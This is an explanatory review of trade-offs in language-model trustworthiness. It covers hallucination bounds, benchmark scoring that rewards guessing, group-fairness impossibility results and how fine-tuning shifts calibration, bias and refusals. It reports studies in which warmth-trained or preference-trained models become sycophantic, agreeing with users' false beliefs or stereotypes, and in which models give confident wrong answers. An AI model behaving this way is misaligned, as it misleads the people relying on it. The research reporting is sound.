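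Kalai and Vempala's theorem puts a lower bound on hallucination. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) instead reports that Kalai and Vempala showed that hallucination sets a lower bound on calibration error, and that reducing overconfidence also reduces hallucination. The theorem can be rearranged to give a minimum for miscalibration, but that minimum rises as hallucination falls. In the example above, a model that hallucinated only 5% of the time would have a miscalibration of at least 0.14. Reducing overconfidence may well reduce hallucination in practice, but this theorem is not evidence that it does.

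Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Developers train models further after the text-prediction stage, which can reduce hallucination but make the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated in this sense.

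However, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under similar assumptions that hallucination depends on the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. A model that never makes such statements cannot hallucinate, and one that does will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Adding training data does not solve this as long as the model keeps making unseen statements.

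Under their strict definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, so even a correct new deduction would count as an error. The result therefore supports having a model abstain on arbitrary facts or look them up, but not stopping it from drawing conclusions.

### How tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala also worked on, extends the argument to models that receive a prompt and can answer "I don't know". It compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, then sorts them by whether the model gives them a probability above a cut-off. If we ignore small correction terms and miscalibration, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice the error rate of this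 sorting. If the sorting misclassifies 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false.

This links hallucination to the usual reasons classifiers fail. The facts may follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or the model may represent the task badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one D. Unusual questions and errors in the training text also cause mistakes.

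Developers could then train a model to abstain on questions it is likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This scoring is the threshold rule with t = 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

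They recommend changing these established benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because the established ones would still penalise a model for abstaining sensibly. Each question would state its confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer, much as some school examinations tell candidates that wrong answers lose marks. Testers could then check for "behavioural calibration", meaning that a model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. The model doesn't have to give a numerical confidence score, because testers can compare its correct and wrong answers at several thresholds.

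Stating the threshold matters because the ranking of models depends on it. The AA-Omniscience index, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. In the spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 came third despite being the most accurate model. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.7 would have come first because it gave the fewest wrong answers, although all three leading models would have scored below zero. This recalculation assumes that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more often.

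Developers can also train a model for every threshold at once. To see how, multiply all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This doesn't change which choice is better at any threshold. A system with confidence q in an answer should give it at every threshold below q. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its score is:

if right: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

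if wrong: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

Doubling these gives 2q − q² and −q², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used, correctness − (q − correctness)². Their model learned to state a confidence, and a user can apply any threshold to it afterwards. The training reduced calibration error enough to show that changing the reward can bring a model close to what the threshold rule requires, at least on familiar questions.

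### Doubts about the grading explanation

Kalai and colleagues prove that accuracy-only tests favour guessing, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from those tests. Developers' own choices must matter too, because Claude Opus 4 attempted far fewer questions than GPT-4o on SimpleQA Verified, although their developers compete on many of the same public benchmarks.

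*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument about grading but also lists other causes of overconfidence. Preference training can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, and fine-tuning can concentrate probability on fewer answers. Damani and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that the reward used in training strongly affects a model's confidence, which is narrower than the claim about public benchmarks.

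A penalty also works only if the system has some way of telling its good answers from its bad ones. If the penalty is high, a program that always abstains can beat a useful model, as it would have beaten all three leaders on AA-Omniscience at a penalty of 9. Testers would therefore need to report both each model's score and how many questions it answered.

Search tools reduce a model's need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that abstention still matters because accuracy-only grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the answer. Search also does not prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

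They concede more to the complaint that "right", "wrong" and "don't know" are too few categories. A $10 error in an income limit is less serious than a $1,000 error, and a good reply might ask the resident a question or leave out a doubtful detail. They still argue that three categories are better than two. They also accept that any stated threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, because the real harm of an error depends on the application and the user. They reply that a model can still be graded objectively on whether it follows the threshold it was given, and an office can then choose the threshold that suits its work.

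### Factuality and admitting limits in a Dutch government test

A model that answers more factual questions correctly does not necessarily abstain when it should. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested 31 models in Dutch for use by the City of Amsterdam and other public bodies. They first asked an advisory board of city staff what mattered to them, and the board considered it acceptable for a model not to answer if it was open about its limits. The researchers therefore measured "honesty" separately from factuality.

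The factuality score averages results on translated samples of 100 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, adjusted for difficulty. The researchers also wrote a new honesty test, HonestCityBench, with 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer. Some contain a false assumption, such as one that asks who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although the country has never had one. Others ask for information more recent than the model's training data, leave out something essential, require narrow specialist knowledge or ask the model to handle something other than text.

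Three language models judged each reply, and the researchers checked the judges against human ratings. The score is the share of prompts where the tested model acknowledged the problem, so "honesty" here is closer to abstaining when appropriate than to giving replies that match the model's own information.

| Model | Factuality | Honesty | Recent information | False assumption | Missing information | Not text |
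|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

GPT-5 had the highest factuality score but acknowledged its limits about a third as often as GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Samson and colleagues describe GPT-5's honesty score as the lowest in the study, but four smaller models scored lower in the full results, including GPT-5 Nano at 0.12. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model with a much lower factuality score, scored almost as high on honesty as GPT-4o. Across all 31 models, the correlation between factuality and honesty scores, calculated from the published results, is about 0.34.

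The average doesn't show where the two OpenAI models differ. They were about equally likely to point out missing information, which is the case closest to a resident's incomplete message, but GPT-5 was much less likely to correct a false assumption or to say that it lacked recent information. No model scored above 0.12 on specialist knowledge, the category not shown, so it barely distinguished them. Models may be overconfident about specialist questions, but some of their answers may also have been right. The judges looked for an acknowledgement of limits, so they would have counted a correct answer without one as a failure.

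The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning or set it to its lowest level, so GPT-5 might score differently at its usual settings. The trouble earlier reasoning models had declining unanswerable questions therefore cannot be the main reason for GPT-5's low score here.

Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training rewards confident answers because people find them helpful, but they did not test this. Their evidence that newer models are more factual but less honest comes mainly from two companies' models, and the Mistral models they compare also differ in size. Lexin Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported a similar pattern in *Nature* in 2024, finding that early language models often avoided questions, whereas larger models trained more to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers often missed these errors on difficult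 questions.

HonestCityBench has the same weakness as the ambiguous half of BBQ. A program that replied "I can't answer that" to every prompt would score close to 1, because none of the prompts calls for a straightforward answer. The benefits office could avoid this by mixing questions that its leaflets cover with questions that they do not, and scoring the whole set with the threshold rule. On a test with 50 of each, a program that always abstained would score 0. An assistant that answered 40 of the covered questions correctly and abstained on the rest would score 40. At a threshold of 0.8, also giving wrong answers to ten of the uncovered questions would cancel all 40 points.

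## Where fairness conflicts with calibration and factuality

The threshold rule treats equally confident answers alike, whoever asked the question, but it may not be fair in every sense. Suppose the benefits assistant is right more often for residents who write in English than for those who write in Vietnamese. A filter that lets any mistakes through can make its released answers equally trustworthy in both languages, but it cannot also release the same share of the correct answers and the same share of the wrong answers in both. Fairness can also conflict with factuality when the true answer to a question differs between groups, because a model trained to treat everyone alike may give a false answer.

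### Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In a dispute over its fairness, the data supported both sides' claims. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of those who received one went on to reoffend.

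Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. They consider any score that estimates the probability that a person has some property, and three conditions that it might meet:

- The score is calibrated for each group separately.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
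- People who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions are a general form of equal error rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property. All three conditions can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of members who have the property, and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate:

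p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which gives y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a score that only nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any score, whether it comes from a caseworker's judgement or from software.

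Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a similar result for a simple high-risk or low-risk rating:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

Precision is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. In the data ProPublica released, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

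Different base rates therefore explain much of the gap that ProPublica found, but the gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that if courts give longer sentences to people with high-risk ratings, non-reoffenders in the group with more false positives will serve more time on average than non-reoffenders in the other group.

### The same conflict in a confidence filter

For the benefits assistant, the property to predict is whether an answer is correct, so a group's base rate is the assistant's accuracy on that group's questions. Suppose two groups of residents each ask 1,000 questions, and the assistant answers 80% of group A's questions correctly and 50% of group B's. In both groups, the filter passes 90% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it passes are correct.

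| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before filtering | 800 | 500 |
| Correct answers released | 720 | 450 |
| Wrong answers released | 80 | 50 |
| Accuracy of released answers | 90% | 90% |
| Share of wrong answers released | 40% | 10% |
| Share of questions answered | 80% | 50% |

The 40% and 10% follow from Chouldechova's equation. For group A, (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.4. For group B, the first factor is 1 instead of 4, which gives 0.1.

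A released answer is equally trustworthy in both groups, but when the assistant makes a mistake, the filter is four times as likely to let it through for group A. Group B is worse off in that half its questions go to a caseworker, compared with a fifth of group A's.

Raising either of group B's figures to match group A's would hurt group B. If the filter released 40% of group B's wrong answers, as it does for group A, it would release 450 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to 69%. If it answered 80% of group B's questions, at least 300 of the 800 answers would be wrong, because the assistant has only 500 correct answers for group B. Lowering group A's figures would hurt group A instead. If the filter released only 180 of group A's correct answers and 20 of its wrong ones, released accuracy would stay at 90% and the share of wrong answers released would match group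 B's 10%, but 80% of group A's questions would go to a caseworker.

The conflict would disappear if the assistant were equally accurate for both groups. If it also answered 80% of group B's questions correctly, a filter with the same precision and the same pass rate for correct answers would produce identical figures for both groups. A perfect filter would also remove the conflict, but group B would still get answers to only half its questions.

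A court cannot change how many defendants reoffend by using a better risk score, but the office can raise the assistant's accuracy for group B, perhaps by correcting poor translations of its leaflets. It could also equalise accuracy by making the assistant less accurate for group A, but that would help nobody.

### What filters do to the worst-served group

The illustration assumes that released answers are equally accurate in both groups, but in experiments with filters their accuracy has differed between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets in which an irrelevant feature often accompanies the correct label. In one dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and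 miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated.

Two of the datasets contain text. The misleading feature is negation words in MultiNLI (MNLI), the sentence-pair task, and any mention of Christianity in CivilComments, where the task is to identify toxic comments. Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by label and feature, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the confidence threshold.

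Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer questions, but accuracy in the group that started lowest often rose little or fell. On MultiNLI, keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell further. On the other three datasets, it rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

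A filter that removes low-confidence answers can lower a group's accuracy, because if most of the group's answers are wrong, most of its very confident answers may be wrong too. Jones and colleagues prove that raising the confidence threshold improves accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and reduces it in one that starts below. Their proof covers a broad class of symmetric, roughly bell-shaped confidence distributions, with wrong answers counted as negative confidence. Overall accuracy can rise steadily even as one group's accuracy falls, so an office that looks only at the average would not notice the decline.

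They also compared each filter with a hypothetical one that releases the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the benefits illustration, the hypothetical filter's released answers would be about 95% accurate for group A and 83% for group B. The real filters did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst group, so the illustration's 90% accuracy for both groups looks optimistic.

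Jones and colleagues largely solved the problem by training models to minimise the error in the group with the highest error, rather than the average error. Accuracy at full coverage became much more similar across groups. Filtering then improved accuracy in the worst-performing group on every dataset, though small shortfalls remained on two of the image datasets. The method requires group labels for the training data, which developers do not always have.

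The text experiments used BERT, an older language model, to choose among fixed labels, and many of the groups were types of input rather than types of people. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering can widen a gap, but a poor guide to how much it would widen one in an assistant that writes its own answers. The office would have to measure coverage and the accuracy of released answers separately for each group, at the threshold it plans to use.

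### Correcting confidence separately for each group

A confidence score can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated in every group. Suppose the assistant gives many answers a confidence of 0.8, half of them to group A and half to group B. If 90% of the answers to group A are correct and 60% of the answers to group B are correct, the overall accuracy is 75%. Histogram binning would change 0.8 to 0.75 for everyone. The new score is 0.15 too low for group A and 0.15 too high for group B.

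Fitting the correction separately for each group gives scores of 0.9 for group A and 0.6 for group B. At a threshold of 0.7, all these answers are released under the shared correction, including group B's, 40% of which are wrong. Under the separate corrections, group A's answers are released and group B's go to a caseworker. This protects group B from errors but gives it fewer answers. As long as accuracy differs between the groups, Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also implies that average confidence cannot be equal across groups for right answers and for wrong answers at the same time, unless the corrected scores separate right from wrong perfectly.

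Separate corrections also need enough marked answers from each group, and the office has to know which group a resident belongs to. It can easily detect the language of a message, but it usually cannot tell someone's ethnicity or disability, and the law may not allow it to use that information even if it could.

### Questions whose true answer depends on the group

Some questions have true answers that differ between groups. The US military draft has applied to men but not women, and some diseases are more common in one sex. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to recognise such differences "difference awareness". The paper reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

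They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In each set, the right answer to half the questions singles out one group, while the right answer to the other half treats both groups the same. Four sets are factual and cover religion by country, occupations, US law and grounds for asylum. One legal question concerns a shop that bans headwear for its staff. The shop may turn away an applicant who insists on a baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. The other four sets depend on value judgements, such as which of two assumptions about people would do more harm.

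The researchers use two scores:

DiffAware = correct answers to "different" questions ÷ all "different" questions

CtxtAware = correct answers to "different" questions ÷ (those answers + "same" questions where the model singled out a group)

One model might pick the right group on 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly single out a group on 200 of the "same" questions. It would score 0.6 on DiffAware and 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75 on CtxtAware. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on DiffAware, while one that always does can score 1 on DiffAware but at most 0.5 on CtxtAware.

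Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored highest of ten models on two existing fairness tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval, with scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. They seldom scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to do better on CtxtAware, but DiffAware scores did not correlate with MMLU scores.

Wang and colleagues then gave three of the larger models four kinds of instruction to avoid bias. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the value questions, but some factual answers changed too. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Such a change is better evidence of a conflict with factuality than a low score alone, which might only mean that the model didn't know the fact. Prompts that encouraged the models to distinguish between groups raised DiffAware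 but lowered CtxtAware.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise these differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a situation called for different treatment and then answer the question. This method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

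Some of that gain may come from drawing distinctions everywhere, which DiffAware does not penalise. Only half the questions called for different treatment, but in every set Llama 3 8B decided that at least 98.9% of all the questions did. GPT-5.6 Luna's share ranged from 11% in one set to 97% in another. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct first decision instead of the opposite one made little difference to their final answers. Zhang and colleagues used only the value questions, so their results do not show whether deciding in two steps would help with law or statistics.

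### Historical images and the *Fact-or-Fair* test

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini generated images of black Vikings and Asian Nazis even when prompts did not request them. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The case led Huang, Yan and colleagues to test factual accuracy and fairness together in *Fact-or-Fair* (2025).

Huang and colleagues collected 19 US statistics, such as income, crime rates and life expectancy, broken down by sex and race. Objective questions require the model to identify which group has the highest or lowest value. Subjective questions describe an everyday situation, such as a security guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have shoplifted. The description gives no evidence for choosing one person over another, so Huang and colleagues want the model's choices to show no pattern by sex or race.

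The table gives some of their results, out of 100. On the objective questions, guessing would score about 50 for sex and 25 for race.

| Model | Facts, sex | Facts, race | Fairness, sex | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1 | 52.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| DALL-E 3 (images) | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |
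| FLUX 1.1 (images) | 49.1 | 23.5 | 91.7 | 30.4 |

Huang and colleagues also prove that factual accuracy limits one part of their fairness score, which measures how evenly a model's answers spread across groups. For questions with k options and an accuracy of a, the most even spread possible is:

maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

With two options, the maximum is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, about 0.47 at 90%, and 0 at 100%. The proof is sound, but the trade-off follows from scoring one set of answers in two incompatible ways. If a question has one right answer, a model should always give it, even though its answers then show no variety. When Huang and colleagues measure accuracy on the objective questions and fairness on the subjective ones, GPT-4o scores at least 96 for fairness and has the highest average accuracy. The practical difficulty is recognising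 which kind of question someone has asked. A request for a picture of a doctor leaves sex and race open, whereas a request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943 largely does not.

The fairness score also rewards a model for giving the same spread of answers when asked which group is highest and which is lowest, so a model that always answers "male" gets full marks. The subjective questions offer no "unknown" option, so picking a shoplifting suspect at random counts as fair, even though a sensible assistant would refuse to choose.

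A model can also score highly and still rely strongly on stereotypes. When a prompt stated which race had the highest rate of something and then asked who was most likely to fit the description, GPT-4o chose a person of that race 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It used a true statistic about a group to guess about an individual, which is the kind of error that BBQ's ambiguous questions test for.

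### Whether the fairness criterion is at fault

Many of these conflicts arguably come from a badly chosen fairness criterion. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers favour equal treatment partly because it is easy to test by swapping the group in a question and checking whether the answer changes. They point out that DiscrimEval even expects a model to be equally willing to recommend a date with someone of any age or sex. A more sensible criterion would require the same answer when group membership is irrelevant and a different one when it matters. Under that criterion, a correct statement about the draft is not unfair, and the conflict with factuality largely disappears.

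This response is convincing for questions of fact, but less so for questions of value. In one of Wang and colleagues' sets, the correct answer is to make a greater effort to recruit groups that are underrepresented in an occupation. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to pick the sets that match their values and not to average across sets. Even the factual sets need updating, since the legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024.

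The choice of criterion matters for the impossibility theorems too. Chouldechova notes that giving high ratings to equal shares of each group may suit hiring but is hard to justify when predicting crime. In the benefits illustration, the office could reasonably ignore the gap between 40% and 10%, because residents care whether they get an answer and whether it is right, and group A receives more wrong answers partly because it receives more answers. But under any criterion, group B still gets answers to 50% of its questions and group A to 80%.

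### Causal models as a proposed solution

*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews 144 papers from a workshop on trustworthy language technology. It describes a shift from studying fairness on its own to treating it as one constraint among several. *Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms why such constraints clash. It argues that each constraint requires a model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes, such as a person's sex or race for fairness, or the setting for robustness. Accuracy, by contrast, rewards a model for using any pattern that helps it predict, including patterns linked to sex or race.

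Their solution is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and decide which routes from a protected characteristic to the outcome are acceptable. The model should keep those routes and ignore the rest. The benefits assistant may properly take age into account when answering a question about pensions, but it should not assume from someone's age that they can't use an online form.

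They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients and models that predict who will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects the outcome through laboratory results, which they accept as a medical reason, and through insurance type, which they treat as an unfair stand-in for age. A standard fairness method that brought the average predictions for both age groups closer together weakened age's influence through both routes and made predictions less accurate. The causal model used only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity. It scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method that used less causal knowledge and trained on data from more hospitals did best at an unfamiliar hospital.

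The simulation is weak evidence that the approach works in general. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations that generated the data, so they knew the true graph, and they tested only one graph. Their explainability score is the share of the predictions' variation that comes from approved inputs, and the causal model used only approved inputs. It was also the only model with direct access to the hospital's identity, which affects readmission in the simulation, so its higher accuracy may partly reflect better information. They acknowledge these limits but argue that the graph justifies including the hospital.

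Applying the method to a language model would be harder because the model has no short list of inputs to keep or drop. Binkyte and colleagues consider a full causal specification impractical for models of this size. They also concede that some conflicts concern values, since people may object to using a characteristic even when it does affect the outcome. A causal graph can make that disagreement explicit, but people still have to decide which causal paths are acceptable.

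The idea is most useful for conflicts between fairness and factuality, where it gives a reason to keep some differences between groups and remove others. It cannot remove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to every way of producing a score, including a causal model. If the assistant remained less accurate in Vietnamese, a filter that had the same precision in both languages and passed the same share of correct answers in each would still send a larger share of Vietnamese speakers to a caseworker.

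## How fine-tuning, retrieval and compression shift the facets

Organisations that adopt a language model usually modify it, for example by training it further on their own records, connecting it to a collection of documents, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. They normally do this to improve one property, but each change alters the weights or the prompt, which the model's other properties also depend on.

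### Scoring one configuration on all four facets

A configuration is a model together with its prompt, documents and settings. Si and colleagues used a different one for each facet.

The claim that GPT-3 beats smaller models on every facet "with appropriate prompts" therefore combines results from several configurations. For example, Si and colleagues did not run BBQ or measure confidence with retrieved passages in the prompt. Later experiments suggest that such passages can change both results.

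This gap matters to a deployer because each resident deals with a single configuration. If the benefits office combined the best-calibrated prompt from one test with the most accurate document collection from another, it would release a configuration that nobody had tested.

The office could avoid this with one set of, say, 500 questions for which caseworkers have worked out the correct answers. It would ask each question in a leaflet's wording, then in a resident's wording, and then in the resident's wording with only the name changed, and record a confidence score with every reply.

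Accuracy on the leaflet wording measures factuality, and the drop in accuracy on the resident's wording is the generalisation gap. If changing the name alters more replies than repeating the same question does, the extra changes indicate social bias. Comparing the confidence scores with accuracy gives the calibration error. The office can rerun the same questions after each change to the system to see its effect.

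### Preference training

Preference training adjusts a model's weights so that it favours the replies that people, or another model, judged better. The judges compare whole replies, so the training can also reinforce an agreeable manner or a confident tone.

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four models with 1.4 to 7 billion weights before and after training on about 100,000 pairs of better and worse replies from an Anthropic collection of conversations. The models first learned to imitate the better replies (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from comparisons between the better and worse replies through one of two methods.

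The share of stereotyped statements that the models agreed with rose from less than 0.4 to over 0.8, an average increase of 150%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25%. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from the first stage, before training included any worse replies.

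The bias and ethics results may both come from models becoming more likely to say yes. The bias test measured whether a model agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, and the ethics test measured whether it judged 983 immoral actions to be against human morality. "Yes" was always the bad answer on the first test and the good answer on the second, so a model that simply said yes more often would do worse on bias and better on ethics. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users. Adding statements that contradict stereotypes to the first test and harmless actions to the second would show how much of each change comes from agreeableness.

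Calibration seems to suffer at the second stage instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's lack of a proper scoring rule, which text prediction and supervised fine-tuning both use. DPO rewards a model for favouring the better reply over the worse one, even if its probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right.

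A larger 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks with general capability showed a similar difference, with RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. The comparison covers every step in turning a base model into a chat model, so it cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

All these models are old and most are small, and developers can now train for calibration directly. The results are still a reason to test after each stage of training, because testing only the finished model would not show which stage made it less reliable.

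### Training for a warmer tone

A public office might want its assistant to sound kinder, but fine-tuning a model for warmth can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They took real conversations between people and language models, had the models' replies rewritten to be warmer while aiming to keep the content, and fine-tuned each of the five models on the rewritten conversations.

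The warm models made more errors on every set of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The overall increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average. When the user also stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the difference was 11.9 points.

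Warmth explains these errors better than fine-tuning in general. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers note that the cold and warm replies may differ in ways other than warmth.

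An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested two of the original models with a prompt to be warm instead of retraining them. The effects were smaller and less consistent than with retraining, but errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

Standard tests would mostly have missed the problem, because scores on MMLU and on school mathematics barely changed, apart from an 8.6-point fall on MMLU for the smallest model. Residents who write to a benefits office are often distressed and may have the rules wrong, so the office should include such messages in its tests. The experiments did not measure calibration or social bias, so the effect of warmth on those facets is unknown.

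### Fine-tuning on a specialist subject

An office might fine-tune a small model on its past letters to teach it the subject and the house style. This training can also change how the model answers unrelated questions, because those answers depend on some of the same weights.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on questions and documents from healthcare, law or finance. The table gives two percentage scores before and after training. The TruthfulQA score is the share of probability that the model assigns to true answers. Paramkusham calls this "factual calibration", but it is closer to factuality. The other score, which lies outside the four facets, is the share of 200 harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

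| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| TinyLlama 1B, TruthfulQA | 37.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, not refused | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, not refused | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| TinyLlama 1B, not refused | 100 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

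Training on the same financial data lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by 5.6 points and raised Llama's by 2.1, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another. Truthfulness and refusal can also move in opposite directions within one model, as when training on law made Llama slightly more truthful but slightly less likely to refuse.

Paramkusham also ran BBQ, but only on the first 100 examples, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points. Gemma's and Llama's scores changed by at most 3 points, so the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2024 workshop paper that tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the whole model. Adapters kept accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning, but their effect on fairness varied between groups, and they sometimes amplified existing bias.

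Attempts to repair the damage can make it worse. Paramkusham mixed the specialist data with supposedly safe replies from the same Anthropic collection that Li and colleagues used. The share of harmful requests that Gemma and Llama did not refuse then rose by a further 9.6 points on average. Most of those replies are helpful answers rather than refusals, so the models may have learned from them to comply. A different method, which added separately trained "safety" weights, left refusals almost unchanged but lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by about another 4 points.

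Scoring errors can look like effects of training. The first version of the study reported that training on law made Llama fail to refuse 70% of harmful requests. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed refusals written with a curly one. The corrected figure is 10.2%.

### Retrieval, bias and overconfidence

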